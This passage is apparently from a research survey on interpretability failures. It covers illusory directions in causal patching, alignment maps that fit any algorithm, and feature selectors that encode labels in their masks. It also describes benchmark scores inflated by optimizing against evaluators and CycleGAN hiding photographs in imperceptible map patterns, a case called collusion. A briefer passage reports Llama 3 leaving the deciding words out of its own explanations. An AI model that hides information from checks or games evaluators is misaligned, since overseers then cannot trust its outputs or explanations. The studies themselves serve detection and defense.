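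Wu and colleagues are right that a direction the model really uses can have a disconnected part, because some of the variation that inputs cause in activations will have no later effect. If a direction loses its effect when that part is removed, that is a reason to suspect the direction, but not proof that it is unused.

They also criticize the experiments. The direction in GPT-2's MLP layer changed only 4.2% of answers, which they consider a failure to find anything because they often see figures around 85% in their own work. A large percentage drop in the model's preference for the right answer can also mean little. If a patch lowers the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a network often spreads a signal over several parts, so it matters if patching a single part consistently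 removes half the preference. That is reasonable, but it means the GPT-2 direction had a partial effect and did not convincingly imitate the real one.

The criticism of the factual experiments is stronger. For each pair of facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction and tested it on that same pair. A direction that simply makes the model return the other fact's answer would pass this test but probably fail on any other pair. These results show what a search can do with very little data, but careful users of DAS would train and test it on many different examples.

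### Planted pathways

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defined a hidden pathway as a part of a network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behavior during an intervention. No one knows for certain which patches in a real model work for the right reason, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added their own hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on every test sentence, and by switching them off, Liu and Chen could identify exactly which patches depended on them.

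One task was to continue a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the three designs where the planted pathway pushed single units outside their normal range, the pathway supplied more than half of the decision in 81% to 100% of successful DAS patches. In the fourth design, every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. DAS used that pathway in only 6% to 25% of successful patches. When the task was to choose between "is" and "are", where GPT-2's own signal is strong, DAS mostly did not use the planted pathways.

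One defense is to check whether the patched activation resembles natural ones. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance, because patches that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine patches were. Liu and Chen got better results by checking units later in the network. They forced these units back into the range they have in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. This detected the visible pathways well but was unreliable for unusual combinations of normal values.

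In GPT-2, penalizing DAS for unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of successes that relied on visible pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate on the pronoun task fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when DAS was barred from the directions that carried the real signal, almost all of its remaining successes on that task came from planted pathways, even with the penalty.

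In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches depended on units outside their normal range, which suggests that the problem is rare in ordinary use. However, Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had advised running these searches because they expected fewer illusions. The result therefore does not show how common illusions are inside MLP layers. The measure also detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every unit stayed in range.

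Liu and Chen did find some suspicious cases in Qwen2.5-7B, the most recent of the four models. When they barred DAS from its original direction and from one or a few of the directions in which activations vary most, about 30% of its successes on the "is" or "are" task depended on out-of-range activity. They call these cases only candidates, because later layers can compensate when a test restricts them.

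### Maps that fit any algorithm

Researchers often use DAS to test a claim about a whole algorithm. For the sentences about Mary and John, the algorithm might first determine which name is repeated and then return the other. The researcher chooses a function φ, called an alignment map, that turns a layer's activation into new coordinates, and reserves some of them for the algorithm's intermediate result. The test has four steps:

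1. Run the network on two inputs and apply φ to both activations.
2. Replace the reserved coordinates in the first run with those from the second.
3. Apply the inverse of φ and let the network finish.
4. Compare its output with what the algorithm would return after the same swap.

The share of matches is the interchange accuracy, which serves as the fidelity score. DAS normally limits φ to rotations, but the general theory allows any function with an inverse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for the task fits any network perfectly under five assumptions:

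- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always have different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would produce it.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can match the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because the activation identifies the input, a flexible map can compute the algorithm's intermediate result by itself and then select an activation that makes the network give the required output. The fit therefore shows what the map can compute, and it requires only that the network preserve its input and respond to the selected activation.

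The experiments went further than the theorem by showing that a map could fit a network well even when the network could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used maps that were neural networks with several layers. One task was to decide whether two pairs of inputs were both equal or both unequal. For small networks with random, untrained weights, the most complex map reached over 80% interchange accuracy. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, accuracy reached 100% for untrained language models from the Pythia family. One Pythia model began to learn this task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly throughout training. Linear maps did so only once the model had finished training.

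An untrained network contains no algorithm for finding the right name, so its score must come from the map. Running the same search on an untrained copy is therefore a useful control. If the copy scores high, the trained network's score is not evidence about what it learned.

Another check is to test the map on new material. The flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues trained worked on new sentences with names from the training sentences but failed on sentences with new names, so an ordinary test set is not strict enough. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting.

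They propose limiting the map φ to linear functions where there is reason to think the network stores the information linearly, and otherwise reporting how accuracy changes with the map's complexity. Neither rule is sufficient, because there is growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and no one has a principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

Searches limited to linear maps can also find mechanisms that the model does not use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, searched a Pythia model for a deliberately absurd mechanism, in which the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Neither English nor the model works this way, but the search still found a map that made "the woman" lead to "are" and "the man" to "is". The map, a rotation followed by a linear change to just two coordinates,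 linked a direction that separates the genders to an unrelated direction that controls the verb.

This resembles the misleading directions in MLP layers, but neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant. Gender may matter elsewhere in the model, and the verb direction may be active on ordinary sentences. The paper proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs form tight, well-separated groups along one direction and another direction controls the output strongly enough. It proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. The absurd example is also good evidence against the view that such findings are simply facts about the network, because the rule connecting the two real directions came from the search.

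A more plausible mechanism failed in the same way. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store whether to carry a one. Rotations could not find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map could, and swapping its value changed the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed both coordinates from the activation. Accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them to add. This is strong but not conclusive evidence, since networks sometimes compensate for missing parts.

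The researchers also moved activations to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the output changed. For a feature the model uses, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, the direction that separates the inputs also changes the output. For the carry and the absurd gender rule, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. The model may still store the carry in a non-linear form, but finding it would require a more flexible map, which would also be more likely to fit by chance.

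## Feature selectors that pass the answer through the mask

Most of the searches described so far used a decoder with fixed weights. Many feature selectors instead train together with their decoder, which makes a hidden code possible. The selector is a network that reads a whole input and keeps a few of its features, such as pixels, words or laboratory values. The decoder is a second network, the predictor, which receives only those features and predicts the label. Its success may not mean that the selected features are important, because it can also detect which features the selector kept, and that choice alone can reveal the label.

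### Training a selector and a predictor together

The selector turns an input x into a mask s, with a 1 for every feature to keep and a 0 for every feature to hide. The masked input m(x, s) has a zero or a special symbol in place of each hidden feature. Training adjusts both networks to maximize

average of [ log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ · R(s) ]

Here q is the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct label y, R(s) is a penalty that grows with the number of features kept, and λ is its weight.

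*Learning to Explain* (2018) introduced L2X, which keeps a fixed number of features and so needs no penalty. It looks for the features that share the most mutual information with the label, meaning those that most reduce uncertainty about it. *INVASE*, by Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, proposed a selector of the same name that uses the penalty and can keep a different number of features for each input. After training, either selector explains a new input in a single step.

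The label y can come from the data or from the model being explained. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that when L2X explains a model, its predictor is a surrogate trained to match the model's outputs. The explained model never processes a masked input, so a high score shows only that the predictor can recover the model's answer. LTX (Barkan, Asher and colleagues, *Learning to Explain*, 2023) avoids this by training its selector against the explained model, whose weights are frozen, much as Dabkowski and Gal trained their masking network.

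Joint training remains in use, partly because it seems trustworthy. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) describes the design as a guarantee that the selected features are the ones used for the prediction. The predictor does receive only those features, but the selector reads the whole input, so the answer may depend on features the selector left out.

### How much information a mask can carry

An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If the selector keeps one pixel, the choice of pixel can carry log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, while identifying one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. If it keeps two, there are 306,936 possible pairs, and the choice can carry about 18.2 bits.

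A simple code would reserve one pixel position for each digit. The selector classifies the digit and keeps the pixel in its reserved position, and the predictor only has to learn which digit each of the ten positions stands for. The pixel's brightness doesn't matter as long as the predictor can distinguish a kept pixel from a hidden one. Such a code can develop during training without anyone designing it. If the selector happens to keep one position slightly more often for threes, the predictor can lower its loss by associating that position with "three". The loss then falls further if the selector chooses that position more consistently for threes.

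Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training favors this kind of solution. Their lemma applies when the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and the penalty rises with each added feature. The best solution then keeps at most one feature of any input, because a code with one feature already lets the predictor give the correct label a probability of 1, and more features would only add to the penalty. The penalty, which is meant to make explanations simple, therefore pushes the selector toward a code.

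The argument also works when labels are uncertain. A mask over D features has 2^D settings, and the predictor can assign different class probabilities to each. It could output "certainly a 3" for one mask and "70% a 3 and 30% an 8" for another, whatever the visible pixels look like.

### Features that decide which others matter

A selector can also leave out an important feature while keeping others that matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. A blood test for troponin measures injury to the heart. If the result is abnormal, heart imaging may be the best guide, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector could show only the heart image when troponin is abnormal and only the X-ray when it is normal. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which image it receives, so showing the result as well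 would only add to the penalty. A doctor reading these explanations would not learn that troponin mattered for every patient.

Jethani and colleagues use the term "control flow features" for inputs that determine which branch of a decision applies. They proved that if each branch uses a different set of features, the best solution under joint training omits all the features that only determine the branch.

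*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) extends the result to branches that may share all their features. It considers any feature that matters only through the range it falls in, such as whether the temperature is above 20 °C. The selector can show the temperature on cold days and hide it on warm ones. Once the predictor learns that a hidden temperature means a warm day, it loses no accuracy, and the explanation for each warm day has one feature fewer. The paper proves that some solution of this kind always scores better than the intended one. This solution omits the feature as often as its most common range occurs, which is half the time if there are two equally common ranges. Training may not find this solution, though, and other solutions may omit the feature more often.

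Both groups tested the methods on artificial data in which each input consists of eleven random numbers. The sign of the eleventh determines which of the others affect the label, so the eleventh matters for every input. In the tests by Ellinson and colleagues, INVASE selected it for about 51% of inputs and L2X for about 58%. Jethani and colleagues got 38% to 47% for INVASE and 24% to 62% for L2X, depending on the version of the data. By their lemma, a fully optimized method would never select it. They attribute the nonzero rates to incomplete training in INVASE and to L2X's fixed number of features, which can make it select one that the predictor doesn't need.

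This omission accounted for nearly all the important features that INVASE missed. In tests by Ellinson and colleagues, INVASE found 83% to 90% of the important features. Adding the eleventh number by hand wherever it was missing raised this to at least 99.8%.

### Scoring masks with an independent predictor

Jethani and colleagues trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, to detect selectors that encode the answer in the mask. Its training inputs are masked at random, with each feature kept with probability one half. These masks are unrelated to the input, so EVAL-X can learn only from the values of the features that remain. It then makes predictions from the features a selector chose. If the selector's own predictor is accurate and EVAL-X is not, the mask probably encoded the answer.

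Their own selector, REAL-X, uses the same idea during training. Its predictor learns only from randomly masked inputs, so it never adapts to the selector. The selector learns to choose features that work with this predictor. For comparison, they built BASE-X, which resembles REAL-X but trains its two networks jointly.

The table shows the percentage of MNIST digits classified correctly. A predictor that saw the full image had an accuracy of 97.8%. For each method, the researchers used the setting that kept the fewest pixels while staying within 5% of that accuracy. For L2X, that setting kept a single pixel.

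| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |

L2X's 11.4% is about what guessing would give. Ones make up 11.35% of the MNIST test images, so EVAL-X may have predicted "1" almost every time. EVAL-X's training inputs typically had about 392 visible pixels and practically never just one, so 11.4% is not a reliable measure of how much one pixel reveals. The conclusion that L2X passes the answer through the mask doesn't depend on that figure, because the brightness of one pixel could not identify ten digits with 96% accuracy. BASE-X kept few or no pixels for some ones and sevens, which suggests that it had learned to use a nearly empty mask as one of its signals for the digit.

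REAL-X also lost seven points under EVAL-X. One likely reason is that its selector exploited peculiarities of its own predictor, as a mask search does with a frozen classifier. A jointly learned code cannot explain the loss, because the predictors in REAL-X and EVAL-X were trained on the same kind of random masks.

On the artificial data, REAL-X selected the eleventh number every time. The scores also show that joint training can reverse a ranking. In one version of the data, INVASE was more accurate than REAL-X with its own predictor (71.3% against 70.1%) but less accurate under EVAL-X (66.8% against 68.6%). However, irrelevant features made up 10.7% of REAL-X's selections, compared with 1.3% of INVASE's.

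The researchers repeated the comparison on chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. A predictor that saw the whole image was 78.0% accurate. L2X scored 75.0% with its own predictor and 54.0% under EVAL-X, while BASE-X fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. INVASE scored 52.3% under EVAL-X. About half the X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so these three EVAL-X scores are little better than guessing. REAL-X scored higher than all three methods.

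Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections for each of 50 X-rays by whether the visible regions gave enough information for the diagnosis, with ties allowed. The average rank was 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. This is good evidence that REAL-X showed medically relevant regions, such as the edges of the heart. It is weaker evidence about what the predictor used, because the radiologists judged whether they could make the diagnosis themselves. The methods could also select areas of different sizes, and a larger area gives a radiologist more information.

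### A definition of encoding

A drop in accuracy under EVAL-X suggests that something is wrong with an explanation, but does not define the problem. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) provides a definition. The paper starts with a method that explains pneumonia diagnoses by showing the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair color when it is not. Neither feature is related to pneumonia, but anyone who knows the rule can tell the diagnosis from which feature is shown.

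Suppose the method has selected a set of features v with the values a. Let E_v be 1 if the method selects exactly that set for an input and 0 if it doesn't. The method encodes if, for some explanations that actually occur,

P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

Someone who knows the values of the selected features can still learn more about the label from the fact that the method selected those features. Statistically, the label and the selection are conditionally dependent given those values.

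Puli and colleagues illustrate this with three fair coin flips, A, B and C, each recorded as 0 or 1. If C is 1, the label is a copy of A with a 10% chance of error. If C is 0, it is a copy of B with the same chance of error. The method shows A when C is 1 and B when C is 0.

If the method shows that A is 1, that value alone gives a 70% probability that the label is 1. Half the time C is 1 and the probability is 90%, and the other half the label depends on B and the probability is 50%. But the method shows A only when C is 1, so a reader who knows this can infer a probability of 90%. The increase from 70% to 90% comes from C, which the explanation leaves out.

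A method that always shows A does not encode, because its choice is the same for every input. A method that shows C together with the relevant coin does not encode either. In general, a non-encoding explanation includes every informative input that influenced the selection, a property Puli and colleagues call "what you see is what you get".

The definition covers the single-pixel code and the missing troponin result. It also covers a method that takes a review such as "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", classifies the opinion as negative, and shows only "terrible". That word strongly suggests the right answer, but it isn't about the movie.

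### Why existing scores rank encoding explanations too high

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", masks the selected features and trains a new predictor on the rest. An explanation gets the best score if the remaining features contain no information about the label. The encoding method gets this score in the coin example. When C is 1, it removes A and leaves B and C. B is then irrelevant, and C alone does not make either label more likely, so ROAR does not detect that the explanation omits C, an important feature. Puli and colleagues show that FRESH, which in their analysis deletes the selected features instead of masking them, fails in the same way.

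Training a new predictor on the selected features is no better, as Jethani and colleagues pointed out, because the new predictor can learn how the selection encodes the answer. Carter and colleagues trained accurate networks on scattered pixels, but the same problem makes that accuracy hard to interpret.

EVAL-X does better because it is never trained on the selector's masks. In the version that Puli and colleagues analyze, its score is the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct label, so scores closer to zero are better. They proved that an explanation with the best possible score does not encode. But below the best score, EVAL-X can rank an encoding explanation above one that does not encode. The table shows this for the coins, assuming exact probabilities. Its last two columns refer to a correction described below.

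| What the method shows | Encodes | EVAL-X score | Dependence φ | STRIPE-X score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and the relevant coin | No | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Only the relevant coin | Yes | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always A | No | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always C | No | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

If an explanation may contain only one coin, the encoding method gets the highest EVAL-X score. REAL-X optimizes a similar score, so it should have the same weakness when it can select very little. Puli and colleagues tested this on images made of four patches. The left side was blue or red, and the right side had one animal above another. In blue images, the label depended on whether the upper animal was a dog, and in red images, on whether the lower one was. When REAL-X had to select a single patch, it chose the relevant animal in every image and never revealed the color. Keeping the predictor independent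 prevents it from sharing a private code with the selector, but the selector can still omit a control flow feature, such as the color, when the selection must be small.

STRIPE-X, the correction that Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty for the dependence in their definition:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α · φ

φ = average over explanations of I(E_v; y | x_v = a)

I is the mutual information between the selection and the label once the selected values are known, so φ is zero only if the method does not encode. The researchers estimate I with another network that predicts from the values whether the method would select this set, with and without the label. If the label changes the prediction, the selection carries extra information about the label. They set α to 20. With two equally common labels, guessing scores −0.69, and a method that does not encode should never score lower,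 so they treat any STRIPE-X score below −0.69 as a sign of encoding.

They proved that for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, a large enough α ranks the two correctly. How large α must be depends on the pair. Very slight encoding requires a large α, which also magnifies errors in estimating φ, and these errors can be considerable. On the images with animals, an explanation that showed only the relevant animal scored −0.41 under EVAL-X and −0.87 under STRIPE-X, a penalty of 0.46. The exact penalty would be about 4.3 if both colors and both animals were equally common. STRIPE-X still detected the encoding, but by a much smaller margin than it should have.

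Errors in EVAL-X also cause problems. *Don't be fooled* (2023), which likewise uses a separately trained evaluator, found that selected parts of retinal images scored higher than the full images. Puli and colleagues attribute this result to such errors.

Language models can also act as selectors. Puli and colleagues wrote artificial reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and another for the movie. Each review ended with either a neutral phrase or an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked Llama 3 for the opinion of the movie and the words that mattered, and told it to include every word on which its selection depended. For more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the movie but left out the ending that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score for its five most common selections was −2.78.

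A person might also highlight only the adjective, so this looks more like an omission than a private code. A reader could still conclude that the ending made no difference. The test covered one older model and one artificial type of review, so it doesn't show how often current models do this. However, the instruction to include everything relevant did not prevent it.

### Optimizing explanations for the evaluator

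An independent evaluator is also less useful once people choose explanations to suit it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful when people optimize for it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with movie reviews.

Their simplest method takes the label a model has predicted and selects the words in the review most typical of that label in the training data. It uses no other information about the model, so it would select the same words for any model that predicted the same label. The model's accuracy was 92.5%, and the researchers considered a method exposed if its accuracy under EVAL-X was more than 10% lower. This method's accuracy was 61.5% with one word per review and 77.6% with five. With ten words it rose to 83.7%, high enough to escape detection, and with 100 words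 it reached 92.4%.

Someone with a copy of EVAL-X can search each review for a word that produces the desired label. To do this without a copy, Hsia and colleagues trained four similar evaluators and selected words by majority vote. This method escaped detection with 50 or more words. EVAL-X had never trained with their selector, so the method worked without a code that the two had learned together. It searched for words that networks like EVAL-X respond to, much as an attacker uses one classifier to find adversarial examples for another.

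The proof that the best EVAL-X score rules out encoding does not cover these results, because it assumes exact probabilities and uses their logarithms, whereas Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy and a related ranking score. If a selected word makes the correct label 51% likely, the prediction counts as fully correct for accuracy, but its logarithmic score is −0.67, barely better than guessing. Reporting the logarithmic score would therefore make this kind of gaming harder, though a search could still exploit a learned evaluator's mistakes.

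Hsia and colleagues also inflated two scores that use the explained model as its own decoder. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence falls when the selected words are removed, and sufficiency measures how well it holds when only those words remain. The researchers added a detector for incomplete reviews and made the model respond to them with whatever confidence would improve the scores. For explanations based on the model's attention weights, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations for complete reviews did not change. With the detector, even randomly selected words had a combined score of 0.77, compared with 0.37 for the best ordinary method.

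A low score can also be misleading, because some tasks do not allow fully sufficient explanations. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) give the example of a positive review, "great", and a negative one, "not great". No part of the positive review can guarantee a positive label, because every part of it also appears in the negative one. They found such conflicts in nine of ten datasets of molecules, proteins and text. A selector may therefore score poorly under an independent evaluator because the task is hard, so the gap between the evaluator's score and that of the selector's own predictor is more informative than either score alone.

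### Class information in ordinary saliency masks

A mask can carry the answer even if no selector and predictor have trained together. If a saliency method marks a giraffe and a test blacks out the marked pixels, a new network can learn to recognize a hole shaped like a giraffe. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) splits the class information in a masked image into three terms:

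I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here x′ is the masked image, C its class and M the mask. The test is supposed to measure I(x′; C | M), the information in the visible pixels. I(C; M) is the information in the mask itself. The last term lowers the total when the masked image doesn't fully reveal the mask. If black pixels make the mask easy to read, that term is near zero and almost all the mask's information counts toward the score. The paper found significant leakage with popular methods on real images and showed that a mask's shape alone can be enough to manipulate a score.

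The paper's own test, ROAD, fills removed pixels with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels, which makes the mask harder to recover. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAD for this reason. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) goes further and chooses masks without regard to the image or its class, so I(C; M), the mutual information between class and mask, is exactly zero.

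A mask can also carry information in ways other than its outline. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, tested 12 common saliency methods on small logic problems, where they could work out which inputs determined each answer. They included some inputs that never affected the answer. They trained networks to perfect accuracy, masked the inputs that each method scored low, and trained new networks on the rest.

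The new networks were often more accurate than the remaining relevant inputs should have allowed. Statistical guessing could explain the difference for some problems, but not when the answer depended on an exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Seeing only one of those inputs reveals nothing about the answer. But if a saliency method ranked the first input higher whenever the answer was 1 and the second higher whenever it was 0, the position of the visible input would reveal the answer.

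To look for such codes, Schwenke and Atzmueller compared masked inputs that had the same visible relevant values but received different answers from the new network. Only the supposedly irrelevant inputs could explain the difference. Several methods, including Integrated Gradients, rarely produced such differences on simple problems, but all of them did so consistently on the hardest XOR problem. The cause is still unclear. No predictor had trained with these methods, so the information became a code only when another network learned to use it. This is mainly a problem for tests that retrain a network on masked inputs, but it also means that an input with a high saliency score may not be important.

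### Replacing hidden features with random values

Ellinson and colleagues tried to keep joint training while removing the code. Their method, Hide&Seek, replaces a hidden feature with a random value from the data instead of a fixed symbol. The selector gives each feature j a number m between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

z_j = m_j · x_j + (1 − m_j) · x̂_j

where x_j is the real value and x̂_j the random one. A hidden temperature now looks like an ordinary temperature, so the predictor cannot easily tell that the selector has hidden it.

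In the test with eleven numbers, Hide&Seek selected the eleventh for a median of 100% of inputs. The average stayed above 99.4% even with correlations of 0.9 between the numbers. Training and explanation took about five seconds, compared with over a minute for REAL-X and more than an hour for INVASE. The method was less precise on credit card records with strongly correlated features. When one feature determined which others mattered, 28% to 39% of the features Hide&Seek selected were irrelevant.

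Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if the mask contains only zeros and ones and the random values replacing hidden features fit the visible ones perfectly, because the predictor then receives inputs with the same distribution as real data. In practice they draw each value separately, so a predictor might detect unusual combinations. Even with ideal replacement values, the selector may be able to weakly encode the answer in its choice of which features to hide, because it makes that choice after it receives the input.

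Suppose the label is the sign of a single feature, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. The selector shows the feature when it is positive and replaces it with a random draw when it is negative. The predictor then receives a negative value a quarter of the time, always with a negative label. If the selector instead hid the feature at random half the time, a negative value would come with a negative label only 75% of the time. The choice of when to hide the feature therefore still carries some information about the label, but much less than if a fixed symbol replaced the hidden values, which would reveal the label every time. This probably explains why Hide&Seek did so well in the tests without ruling out leakage completely.

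Similar failures occur in self-explaining networks that process graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these networks can reach the best possible accuracy while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the labels. An attacker can plant such explanations to hide a network's use of a sensitive attribute, but they can also arise naturally. Most existing measures of faithfulness can miss them. The paper proposes a measure that identified both the planted and the natural cases.

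## Hidden information in image-to-image translation

A network that generates a whole image can hide far more information in its output than a feature selector, which can pass an answer only through its choice of what to show. The best-documented case is CycleGAN, which translates images from one type to another. Its training resembles that of several explainers, although it was not built as an explanation method. One network produces an image that a person can read, and a second network, trained alongside the first, has to work with that image.

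### Translating there and back

Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, designed CycleGAN for cases without matching pairs of images, such as when someone has aerial photographs and maps but no record of which map shows which place. Training adjusts four networks together. A generator G turns a photograph x into a map, and a generator F turns a map y into a photograph. Two discriminators, one for maps and one for photographs, learn to tell real images from generated ones, while the generators learn to produce images that the discriminators classify as real.

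The discriminators check whether an image looks like a map, but not whether it is the right map. G could give every photograph the map of some other town and still pass. The cycle-consistency loss is meant to prevent this by requiring each image to survive a round trip:

average of |F(G(x)) − x| + average of |G(F(y)) − y|

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. Zhu and colleagues gave this loss ten times the weight of the discriminators' terms. They noted that the result amounts to two autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input from an intermediate version of it. Here the intermediate version of a photograph has to look like a map. In terms of the common objective, the map is the explanation e, F is the decoder, and the map discriminator acts as the regularizer. Some text explanations have the same structure.

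An honest round trip is impossible for photographs and maps, because many photographs share one map. A map doesn't record the color of a roof or the position of each tree. Suppose two photographs x₁ and x₂ have the same correct map y. F produces only one photograph from y, so

|F(y) − x₁| + |F(y) − x₂| ≥ |x₁ − x₂|

and the average error is at least half the difference between the two photographs. The loss can fall below this limit only if G gives the two photographs different maps.

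The differences can be too small to see. A color map of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. If G moves each value up or down by one brightness step, the map can carry 196,608 bits, or about 24 kilobytes, which is enough to store a compressed photograph of the same dimensions.

### Dots on a roof

Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then tested it on new photographs. One showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain gray in the generated map, but the dots reappeared in exactly the right places when F turned the map back into a photograph. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph and with other kinds of images. When the researchers strongly increased the local contrast of the generated map, they found a fine pattern in areas that had looked empty. A real map did not have this pattern.

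To find out how F used this pattern, they added random noise z to the maps and measured how much the reconstructed photographs changed:

V = average of |F(G(x) + z) − F(G(x))|

V almost reached its maximum with noise of only 3 brightness levels out of 256, which a person would not notice. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. The researchers then smoothed the noise without weakening it, so that neighboring pixels changed together. Its effect quickly dropped to a minimum once the noise was correlated over about two pixels. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in faint differences between neighboring pixels.

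This frequency test does not show that F ignored the visible map, because smooth noise of 3 levels hardly changes the visible map either. In a more informative experiment, Chu and colleagues chose a target photograph and adjusted an unrelated map by gradient descent until F produced the target. Adding a faint pattern was enough for virtually any starting map, and the altered map looked the same as the original. The hidden pattern could therefore override the streets and buildings visible in the map.

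The code was more complicated than a list of objects and their positions. When the researchers edited a tree into a photograph, the generated map changed far beyond the tree's position. When they did this separately for two trees and added both changes to the original map, F drew both trees correctly. But when they added one of the changes to the map of another place, F did not always draw a tree and sometimes drew artifacts. Reading the code would require knowing how it depends on the rest of the map.

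The search for an altered map has the same form as an adversarial attack on a frozen network, but in CycleGAN, F trains too. Chu and colleagues found that the change needed to produce a convincing target became smaller as training continued, and concluded that F was cooperating by becoming more sensitive to such patterns. Part of the decline may occur simply because a network early in training produces poor photographs whatever its input. But the loss rewards cooperation, and earlier researchers had needed noticeable changes to attack variational autoencoders, another type of image generator, in the same way. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 26 anecdotes about unexpected solutions and describes it as collusion.

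### Noise and other defenses

Since faint noise destroys the hidden pattern, one defense is to add noise to every generated map during training, before F receives it. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) tested this and a second defense, a "guess discriminator" that receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and has to guess which is the reconstruction. An ordinary discriminator never compares a real and a generated image of the same scene, which makes hidden patterns hard for it to detect.

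To measure hidden information, they replaced every color in a generated map with the nearest color found in real maps, which removes faint patterns but leaves the visible map almost unchanged. They then recorded how much the error of the reconstructed photograph rose. A larger rise means that the reconstruction depended more on hidden information. The table shows the rise for aerial photographs and for street scenes from a video game, which the networks turned into maps of labeled regions such as "road" and "building". It also shows the weights of the cycle loss in the two directions.

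| Method | Aerial photographs: rise in error | Weights | Street scenes: rise in error | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 21.8 | 10, 10 | 27.4 | 10, 10 |
| With noise | 12.3 | 10, 10 | 9.2 | 5, 3 |
| With guess discriminator | 7.5 | 1, 2 | 11.4 | 1.5, 1 |

Both defenses reduced the hidden information without removing it. Most of these comparisons are hard to interpret because they also used a smaller weight on the cycle loss, which itself weakens the training pressure on the generators to develop a code. Only the noise result for aerial photographs used the original weights, and there noise removed a little under half of the rise. It is also unclear why a guess discriminator should prevent a code, since a perfect reconstruction made from hidden information would fool it. Bashkirova and colleagues tried smaller weights without a defense on the street scenes, but report only that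 the translations became unreliable.

A small rise can be misleading, because a reconstruction that is already poor probably cannot get much worse when someone cleans up the map. UNIT, another translation method, had a rise of only 6.4 on the street scenes, smaller than with either defense. Its average accuracy across the types of region was 7.5%, compared with 22.6% for CycleGAN.

Bashkirova and colleagues also used an independent decoder, a translation network trained separately on matched pairs. It turned generated street scenes back into label maps, which they compared with its label maps for the corresponding real scenes. The overlap was 20.3% for CycleGAN, 23.0% with noise and 20.8% with the guess discriminator, so the defenses made the generated scenes only slightly more readable to this decoder.

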